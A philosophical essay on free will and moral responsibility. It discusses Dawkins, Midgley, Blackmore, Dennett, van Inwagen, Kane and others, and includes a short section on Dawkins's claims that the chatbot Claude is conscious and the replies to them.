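The word "selfish" caused Dawkins more trouble than any other. In *The Law of the Jungle* (1978), the philosopher J. L. Mackie praised *The Selfish Gene* and drew some lessons from it for morality. A year later, the British moral philosopher Mary Midgley attacked them both in *Gene-juggling*. She wrote that genes cannot be selfish any more than atoms can be jealous, because selfishness is a matter of motives. She thought Dawkins's argument failed if the word was only a figure of speech. She considered him an egoist, someone who believes that all human motives are self-interested. When the behaviour of animals did not support this, she said, he attributed the selfishness to their genes and treated a personified gene, rather than the individual, as the real agent.

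Midgley had good evidence that animals are not egoists. Parents look after young who will never repay them. Jane Goodall had seen chimpanzees go up to an animal that had just attacked them and hold out a hand for reassurance. Midgley contrasted such behavior with Dawkins's model of three imaginary kinds of bird. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it, "cheats" accept grooming but never return it, and "grudgers" refuse only those that have refused them. She thought no social animal lived by rules like these.

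Dawkins replied angrily that she had ignored his definition. Biologists call an entity altruistic if its behaviour improves another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour does the opposite. An oak tree that grew fewer leaves than was best for it, letting light reach nearby saplings, would be altruistic in this sense without feeling anything for them. He compared this technical usage to physicists' use of "charm" for a property of some particles. Dawkins also disapproved of egoism in human beings and doubted that our emotional nature was fundamentally selfish.

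He also denied that animals need to calculate to return favours. Large fish queue up for small cleaner fish, which swim into their mouths to eat parasites. A large fish could easily swallow its cleaner afterwards, but usually lets it go. It doesn't need to work out that it will want cleaning again, or even remember the favour. Because both fish keep returning to the same place, large fish that spare their cleaners get cleaned again, and selection favours them.

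Dawkins was right about the definition. If the woman returned the wallet because she felt sorry for its owner, her sympathy was genuine, whatever made genes for sympathy spread among her ancestors. Her genes are selfish only in the biologists' sense and have no intentions, so they can't be the real agents behind her intentions or her action.

But Midgley had reason to be suspicious. In the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins urged readers to teach generosity and altruism "because we are born selfish", which doesn't follow from genes being selfish. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition, he asked readers to mentally delete that sentence. Without it, we have less to rebel against. A mother who loves her baby is not defying her genes, and a woman who returns a wallet need not be either. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) still found the book far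 too one-sided to teach moral philosophers about biology.

Dawkins also said in his 1981 reply that he would have to be more careful about calling an elephant selfish, because elephants might really have feelings like ours, whereas no one could sensibly argue that genes do. He was distinguishing creatures that may have motives from things that biologists only describe as if they had them.

### Benjamin's cornflakes

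A meme, such as a tune or a belief, can spread like a cold, without doing its carrier any good. The British psychologist Susan Blackmore used this idea to argue against the self in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She held that memes do better in groups that people pass on together, such as religions, and that the self is one of these groups, which she called the "selfplex". People who say "I believe this" will defend and repeat an opinion that they might soon forget if they had merely heard it. Memes that get attached to an "I" therefore spread better, and as they accumulate they create the impression that they have an inner owner.

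Blackmore's main example is a man called Benjamin, who has cornflakes for breakfast. Dennett quotes the passage in his chapter of *Are We Free?* (Baer, Kaufman and Baumeister, 2008). Blackmore says that Benjamin's genes and memes, in his environment, produced the choice. He will say that he likes cornflakes or consciously decided to have them, but she thinks this explanation adds nothing, because it is a story he tells afterwards. She accepts that his body and brain made a choice. But people who believe in free will think that a conscious self inside them does the choosing, and since she believes there is no such self, she concludes that Benjamin has no free will. At the end of her book, she answers Dawkins's call to rebellion by saying that there is no one to rebel.

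Benjamin's explanation seems to add something, because it helps us predict what he will do. If he likes cornflakes, he will probably have them again tomorrow and buy more when the packet is empty. If he had them only because there was nothing else in the cupboard, he probably won't. Nobody could make these predictions from a list of his genes and memes without first working out what he likes. He could be mistaken about his reasons, as Johansson and Hall's volunteers were when they defended choices they had never made. But he can be mistaken only if there is a fact about why he chose the cornflakes.

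The account of the selfplex has some support. Psychologists have found that people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. But remembering a word is different from passing it on, and there is no agreed way to count memes, so it is hard to test whether those attached to an "I" spread faster. Even if they do, this wouldn't show that the self is a false story, because true ideas such as multiplication tables also spread from person to person. Blackmore needs separate evidence that the story is false, and she has some against one part of it, the inner controller. Other parts of Benjamin's story, such as that he hates porridge and grew up in Leeds, could still be accurate.

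Dennett agreed with most of Blackmore's reasoning. He too thought the inner controller was a mistake, but he asked why people who believe in it should get to decide what "free will" means. He proposed starting with moral responsibility and looking for whatever gives it to us, if anything does. He found it in the same body and brain that Blackmore says make the decisions, with some help from friends, tools and culture. He also repeated his warning, first published in 1984, against making the self too small. Blackmore's argument makes Benjamin very small by setting aside his genes, memes, brain and body, which leaves nobody to choose the cornflakes.

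If the self is large enough that the woman's friends and upbringing are part of what makes her decisions, it is not obvious why the owner of the wallet should thank only her. Dennett could reply that she is the one who understood the situation and can explain what she did, and that thanking her may affect what she does next time. This seems right, but it means that responsibility depends on more than what took part in the decision.

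Blackmore has tried to live without believing in free will or an inner self. In her *Foreword* to a collection on the subject, she recalls telling her father, who was ninety and had dementia, that her body and brain could manage without a spirit to direct them. He asked why, then, we want to be good. She thinks that evolution and childhood training make most people want to be good anyway. Some of her students worry that without free will they would never get up in the morning, and she suggests they try it. They lie there, get bored, need the loo, get hungry, and carry on with their day.

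Her exercise suggests that people can act without believing in an inner controller, but it doesn't count against a self in Dennett's sense. The student who eventually gets up still knows which lectures are hers and which friend she promised to meet, and her friends still find it useful to treat her as the person who made the promise.

Dennett was less confident that the belief could disappear without harm. He cited an experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler in which some students read a passage by Francis Crick that dismissed free will and others read a different passage from the same book. Those who read the dismissal cheated more on a task that paid money. Later attempts to repeat this result have mostly failed, so it is weak evidence against Blackmore. Dennett also asked whether she was prepared to treat the difference between honesty and cheating as a myth. She doesn't have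 to, because a person with no inner controller can still return a wallet or keep it.

### Basil's car

In 2006 the website Edge asked a large number of scientists and other thinkers to describe a dangerous idea. Dawkins (2006), in *Let's all stop beating Basil's car*, began with retribution, which means making criminals suffer as payback for what they did. He then turned to the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, in which Basil Fawlty's car won't start. Basil warns it, counts to three, gives it one more chance and thrashes it with a branch. The Persian king Xerxes was no more sensible when he sentenced the sea to 300 lashes for wrecking his bridge. Dawkins asks why we don't laugh just as heartily at a judge who punishes a criminal. His argument goes roughly as follows:

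1. Human brains obey the laws of physics as surely as man-made machines do.
2. When a machine goes wrong, we find the fault and repair it. Punishing it would be absurd.
3. A murderer is a machine with a fault, perhaps in his genes, his upbringing or his education. So retribution makes no sense.
4. So responsibility makes no sense either. It is part of a "useful fiction of intentional agents", which our brains construct as a short cut, and we shall eventually grow out of it.

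The conclusion about retribution doesn't follow from its two premises, even though hardly any scientist would deny that brains obey physics and nobody thinks that cars deserve beatings. Basil is ridiculous because he warns a car, which can't understand a warning or start out of fear of the branch, not because the car obeys physics. Most people can respond to warnings while obeying physics. So can dogs, and nobody laughs at an owner for telling one off.

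Dawkins could fill the gap with a further premise, that nobody deserves to suffer for an act that came from causes beyond their control. He seems to believe something like this, since he blames any crime on earlier conditions acting through the criminal's body, heredity and environment. If the premise is true, retribution is unjustified. But free will sceptics and their opponents disagree about exactly this premise, and comparing people with cars does nothing to establish it. The premise would apply equally to immaterial souls if they had not chosen their own characters.

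Responsibility might still make sense even if retribution is unjustified. Dawkins mentions deterrence and rehabilitation as other reasons for punishing people and doesn't argue against them. Deterring crime requires knowing who can be deterred. When a court excuses someone who couldn't understand what he was doing, it is partly separating people who can respond to the threat of a penalty from people who can't. Dawkins suggests that such hearings are as senseless for a faulty man as for a "Fawlty car", but a mechanic also has to distinguish between faults. A driver who ran a red light because he was late needs different treatment from one who had a seizure, even though physics governed both.

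Dawkins thinks evolution built ideas like blame and responsibility into our brains, which would explain why we find them hard to give up. Their evolutionary origin doesn't make them false. Evolution also gave us the ability to judge distances by eye, and we can usually tell which of two trees is nearer.

It also doesn't follow that we should outgrow a useful fiction. Dawkins says the fiction saves us from doing a "truer analysis" of what is going on, which would presumably describe brain cells or molecules. Nobody can predict what a burglar will do by tracing his molecules, just as no chess player can beat a computer by tracing its currents. If we predict him well by asking what he wants and knows, there must be a real pattern in his behaviour.

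The essay is also hard to reconcile with Dawkins's 1981 reply to Midgley, in which he distinguished creatures that may really have motives from things like genes, which certainly don't. In 2006 he called intentional agents a fiction even when the agents are people. If he meant this literally, his readers are fictional agents too, and it is unclear who would grow out of blaming people. Perhaps he meant only that people are not the ultimate source of what they do, but a judge could agree with that and still sentence a burglar to protect other households.

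The essay never mentions free will, but Edge's *Seductive power of a hazardous idea* (2006), a press comment on the answers, cited Dawkins as typical of contributors who thought science had abolished it. He could, however, have rejected retribution and still accepted some kind of freedom that doesn't justify it. Dawkins ended by saying that he was unlikely ever to reach "that level of enlightenment" himself, meaning that he expected to go on blaming people while thinking it irrational.

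### Dennett's reply

According to Dennett's 2008 chapter, Dawkins "dashed off" the piece, later regretted sending it and tried unsuccessfully to retract it. Dennett adds that the published book of answers left it out. As a friend of Dawkins, Dennett was well placed to know, but he doesn't say which part of the essay Dawkins regretted. It would be unfair to treat the essay as Dawkins's considered view, though he may still have agreed with parts of it.

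Dennett called the conclusion a non sequitur. He thought Dawkins had overlooked a middle ground between saints, who never need punishing, and "faulty units", who are so disabled that punishing them would be as pointless as beating the car. Most people are in between and behave fairly well, partly because others hold them responsible when they don't. Dennett suggested that this middle ground might be "homeostatically maintained", as a thermostat maintains a room's temperature. For example, if more people in an office start taking money from the coffee tin, somebody notices and complains, and the thefts become rarer.

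A story that Dennett tells for another purpose illustrates this. When he was a graduate student at Oxford, a friend who was spending the Christmas break in the south of France asked him to bank a fellowship cheque and forge the signature on the receipt. Dennett practised the signature well over a hundred times, but with the real form in front of him his hand trembled, and his forgery was the least convincing he had written. He realised that he was not suited to crime. He was no saint, since he signed the form, but he was not a faulty unit either, because the thought of what might happen affected him and apparently put him off doing anything similar again.

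The middle ground is a good answer to the claim that responsibility makes no sense, but a weaker one to what Dawkins said about retribution. Dawkins could accept that holding people responsible keeps most of them honest and still deny that anyone deserves to suffer. Dennett says in the same chapter that the world's villains surely do deserve condemnation and, under sound laws, punishment. The only support he gives there is that none of us would want to live in a world without punishment.

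Dennett also wondered why Dawkins, of all people, should think that useful fictions are always something to outgrow. He said the selfish gene is itself a useful fiction, an idealization that captures a real pattern biologists could hardly describe any other way. Dawkins might have objected to the word "fiction", since he had told Midgley that he was not using "selfish" even as a metaphor. He had given the word a technical definition, and by that definition some genes are literally selfish.

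But anyone who wants to keep the word "responsible" can do the same. They could define a responsible person as one who can understand a rule, foresee the penalty for breaking it and act accordingly. Most burglars are then literally responsible, and Basil's car isn't. This definition leaves out desert, just as the biologists' definition of selfishness leaves out motives. Dawkins was entitled to say that something was missing, but not that responsibility in this sense is a fiction.

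Dennett was sure that Dawkins had not reached "enlightenment" because he had, quite properly, failed to convince himself. This is a guess. Another possible explanation is that people can know something is an illusion and still experience it. Wegner, who also has a chapter in the collection by Baer and colleagues, says that after years of studying the illusion of conscious will, he still feels that he is doing things. Blackmore reports that most of the scientists and philosophers she has asked reject free will intellectually but live as if they had it. Dawkins may have been one of them.

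### Claudia

Twenty years after the Basil essay, Dawkins was much readier to see a mind in a machine. In May, Dawkins (2026) described in *When Dawkins met Claude* his long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, whose instance he called Claudia. He argued that the longer and more searching the questions a machine can answer like a human, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied the next day in Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026). He argued that machine "consciousness" differs from human consciousness in several ways that count against Dawkins's view, including that it changes with each new conversation, as Dawkins himself had noted. Two days later Dawkins (2026) published letters between Claudia and a second instance, Claudius, and remarked that a new Claude is born with every conversation and dies when the user deletes it. By November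 he was less sure. When Hoskin, in *Dawkins’s leap of faith*, asked whether he still believed Claude was conscious, Dawkins said "I don't know" and added that he had perhaps been foolish to stick his neck out.

Coyne's point, which Hoskin summarises as a new "self" in each conversation, is a better argument against a lasting self than against consciousness. A man with amnesia so severe that he forgets every conversation is still conscious during each one.

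Dawkins can infer a mind from competence and still call agents a fiction if he keeps agency and consciousness separate. Treating something as an agent might be a convenient shortcut, but whether it feels anything is a matter of fact. He told Hoskin that consciousness seems to emerge when brains become complicated enough, and that he saw no reason why it should need "soft, wet brain tissue". But his evidence for Claudia's consciousness was the program's apparent understanding of things such as a novel he was writing. To describe its behaviour as understanding, he already had to treat it as an agent. If agents are only a fiction, behaving convincingly like one is poor evidence of a conscious mind. If such behaviour is good evidence, a murderer who plans a crime and hides the weapon also provides plenty of it, and it becomes hard to regard him as no different from a car that won't start.

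Dawkins himself suggested a reason for caution in a passage that Why Evolution Is True quotes. He asks why natural selection didn't produce "competent zombies", creatures that behave as we do but feel nothing. Perhaps, he says, consciousness is a by-product with no function. Or perhaps pain has to hurt, because an animal could ignore a painless warning and go on taking honey while bees stung it to death. He also wonders whether there are two ways of being competent, one conscious and the other not, and whether we could tell which of them an alien was using. If there are two ways, we can't tell from competence alone whether Claudia is conscious.

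Competence can still be some evidence of consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and two colleagues recently argued in *Nature* that AI built on silicon is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it covers every ability cognitive scientists can measure. On that definition, no test of ability could count as evidence of consciousness, in a machine or in anyone else.

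Dennett's treatment of the chess computer avoids the difficulty. He attributed beliefs and aims to it because doing so predicted its moves, and he didn't infer that it felt anything when it lost a rook. By that standard, both Claudia and the murderer are agents, and we need other evidence to decide whether Claudia is conscious and what the murderer deserves.

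## Dennett's account of free will

Dennett was willing to call a chess computer an agent, but people don't hold chess computers responsible for their moves. He therefore had to explain what people have that makes it reasonable to hold them responsible. In *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he describes free will as a set of abilities that people get from evolution and culture and could have even if determinism is true.

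### Whatever makes us responsible

Dennett told Blackmore that free will is whatever gives us moral responsibility. In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*, he asks what people who worry about determinism are afraid of losing. He thought many of them were imagining a villain, such as an invisible jailer or a wicked neurosurgeon who controls them remotely. Being in the power of such people would be dreadful, but determinism doesn't imply that they exist. He thought anyone who still wants a kind of freedom that determinism rules out should explain what good it would do.

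Defining free will as whatever makes people responsible is circular unless we can tell who is responsible without first asking whether they acted of their own free will. A doctor could similarly define vitamin C as whatever prevents scurvy. That definition is useful because sailors could recognise scurvy by their bleeding gums, without testing for a lack of vitamin C, and so could look for whatever prevented it.

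Dennett needs a similar independent test for responsibility. In his reply to Harris, he says that the people eligible for punishment and reward are those who can respond rationally to reasons such as warnings, threats and promises. We don't have to decide whether somebody has free will to find out whether the threat of a fine stops him from parking on the pavement.

This lets Dennett avoid the circularity. But everyone agreed that scurvy existed, whereas a sceptic doubts that anyone has basic desert. The sceptic will say that Dennett has only shown whom it is useful to hold responsible.

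Dennett gave another definition of free will in a 2014 interview, calling it an ability "to see probable futures" in time to make something else happen instead. *Daniel Dennett on Free Will* (2018), in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, quotes this definition. He didn't mention responsibility, but the two definitions fit together because a threat can't deter someone who can't foresee the penalty.

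### Control and causation

Harris, whose book has puppet strings on its cover, argues that causes going back to the Big Bang determine what we do, as a puppeteer determines what a puppet does. Dennett replies that causing something is different from controlling it. In *Elbow Room* he says, roughly, that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A drone's pilot controls it in this sense. The wind also affects where the drone goes, but it doesn't steer the drone toward a destination or correct its course. Similarly, the distant past affects what we do but doesn't control us. When sunlight bouncing off a ripe apple leads somebody to pick it, she is using information from her surroundings to control herself, and no "Captain Worldaroundme" is pulling her strings.

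Other people are more of a threat. Dennett cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who contrasted Robinson Crusoe alone with someone who has to trade with others. Crusoe only has to make the best use of his supplies, while the trader has to deal with people who have their own plans and may try to read her mind or mislead her. A swindler can take away some of her freedom whether or not determinism is true.

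A drone that steers by its own onboard computer controls itself, though it did not choose its program. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett (2017) argues that no controller can control all of its own controls. If control required this, nothing would control anything, and the engineering field of control theory would have no subject matter. He adds that control is easier when determinism holds, because random events interfere with it.

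Control doesn't require constant attention. Dennett describes a factory worker who handcuffs herself to levers that pull her hands clear each time the press comes down. Weeks ago she consciously chose to protect her hands, and that choice still keeps them safe while she thinks about something else.

Another worry is that if the early universe settled everything, nobody really causes anything. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, reply that this confuses what is sufficient for an event with what is necessary for it. If determinism is true, the exact state of the universe a thousand years ago was sufficient, given the laws of nature, for the woman to return the wallet. But when we call something a cause, they think, we mainly mean that the event would not have happened without it. The exact ancient state was not necessary in this sense, since she would presumably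 still have come to the door if one atom in a distant galaxy had been elsewhere. Her reading the address on the licence was necessary. Her grandparents' meeting was too, so she shares the credit with earlier causes.

Alfred Mele thinks Dennett pays too little attention to how people came to be as they are. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he described a philosopher who has always worked hard because she values her work, and her easygoing colleague Beth. Brainwashers hired by the dean secretly give Beth the same values overnight. The two women are then psychologically alike, but Mele thinks only the first is autonomous in living by those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls theories like his, in which a person's history matters, externalist.

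Mele pressed the point in a 2005 symposium on *Freedom Evolves* in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. Dennett replied in *Natural Freedom* that such thought experiments depend on the "dubious invocation of mere logical or conceptual possibility". This reply is weak, because Dennett himself asked his readers to imagine Gilbert, the robot novelist. Fischer (2003), reviewing *Freedom Evolves*, had already asked why Dennett's own stories deserved more trust than other philosophers' thought experiments.

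Dennett's account of control gives him a better answer. The brainwashers controlled Beth on the night they changed her, so they are responsible for her new values. Once they have gone, nobody is controlling her, and she can question those values just as well as her colleague can. If she learns what happened and keeps the values, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be hers. But this answer makes her history matter a little, at least on the first morning.

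### Dodging gliders

Even if nobody is pulling our strings, determinism may seem to make everything inevitable. Dennett takes the word literally. Something is inevitable if it is unavoidable, so he looks for avoidance in a world where determinism is certainly true, the Game of Life. Most patterns there fall apart when a glider hits them. An "eater" is a small pattern that destroys the glider and then repairs itself. Since the Game of Life can contain a computer, somebody could also design a much larger pattern that detects an approaching glider, works out where it is heading and moves out of the way. Dennett argues as follows:

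1. In some deterministic worlds, there are things that avoid harm.
2. Whatever something avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
3. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.

An obvious objection is that the rule of the game had already fixed that the pattern would move, so there was never going to be a collision for it to avoid. Dennett can answer that the pattern avoided the collision that would have happened if it had stayed put. We normally use the word "avoid" this way. We say that a driver who brakes has avoided an accident, even though the accident never happened.

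This argument works against fatalism, the idea that things will turn out the same whatever we do. If the pattern had done nothing, the glider would have hit it. But the argument doesn't refute incompatibilism, because the pattern could not have avoided sidestepping. An incompatibilist can agree that the woman avoided a guilty conscience by returning the wallet, and still ask whether she could have avoided returning it.

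### From wasps to reasons

An eater can respond to a glider in only one way, and many animals aren't much more flexible. In *Elbow Room* Dennett gives the example of a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she goes in to inspect it. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she may do this dozens of times. But the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who did the experiment in the nineteenth century, found that some wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

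In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett calls creatures with fixed responses "situation-action machines". A "choice machine" instead compares possible actions by predicting what each would lead to. *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a review of the book, points out that this requires regularity in the world, since a creature can only avoid what it can predict.

People can also discuss their choices. Someone who expects to be asked why she did something has a motive to find a good answer before acting, and may change her mind if she can't. Dennett thinks we can remind, scold and reason with ourselves as we do with other people. Someone who wants to eat less sugar can clear the house of sweets today to influence what she does tonight. These abilities depend on language and on a culture that teaches people to give reasons. Dennett therefore says that free will is as real as money or music and, like them, did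 not exist before people did. Infants don't have it, but most later acquire it, much as they learn to read.

Free will also comes in degrees. Dennett compares a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card with a bridge player who wins a trick with her ace when she should have played her six. The player would have played the six if she had noticed its advantage, but the doll would have played the ace regardless. A player who can never see the point of holding back a high card has less freedom at the bridge table than one who can. People do not have to reflect each time to act freely. Dennett counts saying "thank you" out of habit as a free action because the speaker would have overridden the habit if there had been a reason to.

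*Daniel Dennett's Choice* objects that even a thermostat can achieve what is of value in a range of circumstances, but it doesn't "own" the values it seeks. Dennett can reply that a thermostat can't ask whether 20 degrees is too warm, while people can question at least some of their aims. The review is more convincing when it calls his evolutionary history a sketch. Dennett says little about how avoidance in squirrels developed into responsibility in people, and he would need much more evidence to show that it happened as he describes.

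People can question their aims only by relying on other aims, which they got from somewhere. If we trace these back far enough, we reach an infant who wasn't responsible for anything. Dennett answers with a parody: every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. There are mammals, so something must be wrong with this reasoning. Animals gradually became more like mammals over many generations, and none of them was the first mammal. Responsibility could likewise develop gradually in a child, with no first responsible act. This shows that responsibility *can* come from a history that began without it. A sceptic could still claim that a gradual process can produce mammals but not responsibility.

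### The consequence argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave incompatibilists their best-known argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He argued that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything anybody does, so nobody has a choice about anything they do.

To see how the conclusion follows, let P₀ be a complete description of the universe at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and P the statement that the woman returned the wallet. The symbol □ means "necessarily", and → means "if … then". N before a statement means that the statement is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it.

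1. □((P₀ and L) → P), which follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), which is the same claim rearranged.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), since nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
4. N P₀, since nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4.
6. N L, since nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N P, from 5 and 6.

Steps 5 and 7 rely on a rule that van Inwagen called Beta, which lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p → q). The rule seems plausible. Nobody has a choice about whether the sun will burn out, or about whether life on earth will end if it does, so nobody has a choice about whether life on earth will end.

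In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose nobody tosses a coin. It doesn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody could have made sure it landed heads. The same is true of tails. Beta and the principle behind step 3 then imply that nobody had a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails. But people did have a choice about that, because anyone could have tossed it.

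Incompatibilists can repair the rule by saying that people have a choice about something if they could have done something that *might* have made it otherwise. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so on this definition people did have a choice about whether it landed heads, and the counterexample fails.

McKenna, in *A timid response to the consequence argument*, contends that the argument's inference principle still lacks support, because the examples that don't beg the question are inadequate. For example, the sun will burn out whatever anybody decides, whereas the distant past led the woman to return the wallet through her own thinking. Our helplessness about the sun may therefore be little evidence that she was helpless too.

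Dennett thought the consequence argument contained the same mistake as the argument against mammals. Gustafsson (2023) rejects the comparison, and the two arguments do seem different. The argument against mammals works back one generation at a time, so a gradual change can go unnoticed, whereas the consequence argument goes directly from the remote past to the present act.

### The missed putt

Dennett disagrees with incompatibilists mainly about what it means to say that somebody could have done otherwise. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin wrote in a footnote that he had missed a very short putt but could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were". He thought further experiments might confirm this.

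Dennett objects that no such experiment could. If Austin tries ten putts from the same spot and holes nine, nearly everyone would agree that he could have holed the one he missed. But conditions vary slightly between putts, as the sun gets lower, the grass gets drier, and Austin becomes more tired or more relaxed. Dennett says the experiment needs this variation, because an ability survives small changes. Replaying the identical putt would not test Austin's ability. If determinism is true, he would miss every time. If it is false and the ball sometimes dropped, we would learn something about chance.

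We judge machines the same way. When a driver doing 60 miles an hour says her car can also do 80, she means that it would if she pressed harder on the accelerator. The car will never do 80 in exactly the present conditions, but nobody concludes that it can only do 60.

Taylor and Dennett put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways the universe might be. "Austin could have holed the putt" is true if he holes it in some world within a set of worlds similar to ours. The set shouldn't include worlds where years of lessons have made him a champion, but there is no good reason to limit it to worlds exactly like ours up to the moment of the putt. Taken literally, this definition is too generous, because even a hopeless golfer would hole the putt by luck in one of the similar worlds. A better measure is how often a golfer succeeds, as in the test of ten putts.

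*Freedom Evolves* applies the idea to two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on a deterministic computer. The games differ because the computer generates "pseudo-random" numbers, which look random but come from fixed arithmetic. Restarting the series with the same settings would produce the same games in the same order.

Suppose program A loses a game because it failed to castle, a move that protects the king. If A castled in seventy of a hundred similar positions, we say that it could have castled in this one and was unlucky. Program B never castles in such positions because it doesn't calculate far enough ahead to find the benefit, so we say that it couldn't have castled. Both programs follow the same deterministic rules, but the difference between them is real, and a programmer who wanted to improve B would need to know about it.

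Dennett needs to explain which conditions we may vary. Suppose a good golfer misses a putt because his arm goes into spasm. He would hole nine out of ten others, but he couldn't have holed that one. When we judge him, we keep the spasm fixed and vary the wind and the grass. An incompatibilist will ask why we shouldn't keep the rest of his brain and body fixed too. Dennett's best answer is that the spasm would have made him miss in all the varied conditions, however good his reasons for holing the putt. An ordinary lapse of concentration wouldn't have made him miss in all of them, because he might have concentrated if offered a thousand pounds.

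The test has an odd result for very honest people. If the woman would have returned the wallet in every similar situation, then by this test she couldn't have kept it. Dennett didn't see this as a problem. In *Elbow Room* he mentions Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his views. Luther was taking responsibility for his refusal even though he said he had no alternative. On Dennett's account, the woman deserves credit because she would have acted differently given a good reason, for example if she had learned that the man on the licence had stolen the wallet.

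### Who has power over the past?

Taylor and Dennett also claimed to refute the consequence argument. Gustafsson (2020) reproduces their reasoning in full in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*. As Taylor and Dennett present the argument, incompatibilists rely on a rule that if someone has the power to cause one thing, and that thing can't happen without another, she also has the power to cause the other. If determinism is true, the woman could have kept the wallet only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. By this rule, the power to keep it would include the power to cause a different past or different laws, which is absurd.

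Taylor and Dennett say anyone who has taken "Logic 101" should see why the rule fails. They reject it because of what they think a power is. Roughly, somebody has the power to cause an event if she does something in a nearby world where the event happens, and the event happens in similar worlds only if she does that thing. The woman has the power to cause the wallet's return, assuming nobody else would have taken it back. The wallet could not be returned unless somebody had made it, but she has no power over its being made, since in many similar worlds somebody made it and she left it on the seat.

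Gustafsson agrees that it fails, but replies that modern versions of the argument don't need it. They use a weaker rule. Suppose somebody can do something such that, if she did it, a certain statement would be true. Then anything that statement entails would be true as well. If the woman returned the wallet, it would be true that somebody had made it, and saying this doesn't credit her with making it. Now suppose determinism is true and she could have kept it. If she had, either the description of the past or the statement of the laws would have been false. Gustafsson adds two premises:

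- Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the remote past *might* have been different.
- Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the laws *would* have been different.

It follows that she couldn't have kept the wallet.

This answers the charge of bad logic well and moves the dispute to the premises. Gustafsson supports the premise about laws by appealing to the implausibility of anyone's controlling the laws of nature, or else to the view that the laws are in some sense necessary. But the premise rules out more than control. David Lewis argued in 1981 that if he had raised his hand in a deterministic world, some law would have failed just beforehand, without his having caused it to fail. A compatibilist who accepts this can deny the premise without claiming any power over the laws. Whether that is believable is harder to settle than whether the argument is valid.

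Gustafsson's article appeared in the journal *Analysis*, which judges submissions without knowing who wrote them. Taylor and Dennett wrote a rebuttal, but they say in *Lovers of the Consequence argument* that the journal would not consider it because there was no reasonable way to conceal who had written it.

### A place for chance

In 1978 Dennett suggested how some decisions could be undetermined, as libertarians want, without being senseless. In his two-stage model, a partly random process brings considerations to mind, and the person then rejects the irrelevant ones and decides based on the rest. In his example, a woman with a new doctorate must choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of half a dozen considerations and chooses Swarthmore. If another had occurred to her, she might have chosen Chicago. Nobody could have predicted her choice with certainty, but it still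 reflects her reasons.

Dennett didn't think the randomness had to be genuine. A pseudo-random process would bring thoughts to mind just as well, and the woman couldn't tell the difference. He compared this to a lottery, which can be fair whether the organisers draw the winning number before or after they sell the tickets. All the "random" events in somebody's life could be set in her brain at birth, and she would be no worse off as long as nobody could find them out in advance.

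In The Information Philosopher's *Contributions to Daniel Dennett's Fall 2010 Seminar on Free Will*, Bob Doyle complains that libertarians, led by Robert Kane, largely ignored the proposal. Doyle kept asking Dennett to find some role for real indeterminism. Dennett eventually conceded one, saying he would want determinism to be false if he were playing rock, paper, scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing god.

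Dennett also rejected Harris's claim that chance takes away responsibility. Suppose a space pirate will destroy the world unless you answer three questions correctly. He gives you a device with "yes" and "no" buttons and "yes" and "no" pedals. After each question, a sign controlled by a random quantum event tells you whether to use the buttons or the pedals. You press the "no" button when he asks whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois, the "yes" button when he asks whether dugongs are mammals, and the "yes" pedal when he asks whether proteins consist of amino acids. Not even a being who knew the whole past and all the laws of nature could have predicted your movements, yet you deserve credit for saving the world. The example works because chance affects only how you answer, while your knowledge determines what you answer, so it doesn't help a libertarian who wants the answer itself to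 be undetermined.

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, says that free will requires that we have the power to be the ultimate originators of at least some of our purposes. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees somebody being attacked. She tries to make herself stop and help, and at the same time tries to go on to the meeting. It is undetermined which effort will succeed, but Kane thinks she will be responsible either way, because she was trying to do both.

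In *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, Lemos (2017) defends this view, arguing that her choice is undetermined but not random because it is a product of her effort whichever way it goes. Dennett replies that it is a product of her effort and a coin flip. Kane says that the undetermined event must respond to what is going on in her own will. But if her will determines how the coin lands, the outcome isn't undetermined, and if it doesn't, the coin could just as well have landed years before. This objection seems right about the choice between stopping and going on. Her efforts explain why she might do either, but nothing about her explains why she did one rather than the other.

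Lemos also thinks luck is a problem for Dennett, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Ann and Barbara both have the abilities that Dennett requires for responsibility, but Ann chooses badly and Barbara chooses well. If determinism is true, factors beyond Ann's control explain why she didn't do as Barbara did. Dennett answers that the two might differ by a single coin flip in the brain. In that case there is nothing in Ann's brain to repair, and she has nothing to regret except that an uninformed choice turned out badly. He says that in life "you have to take your chances". This explains why we needn't think Ann is defective, but it seems to make it harder to justify blaming her more than Barbara, since they differ only by the coin flip.

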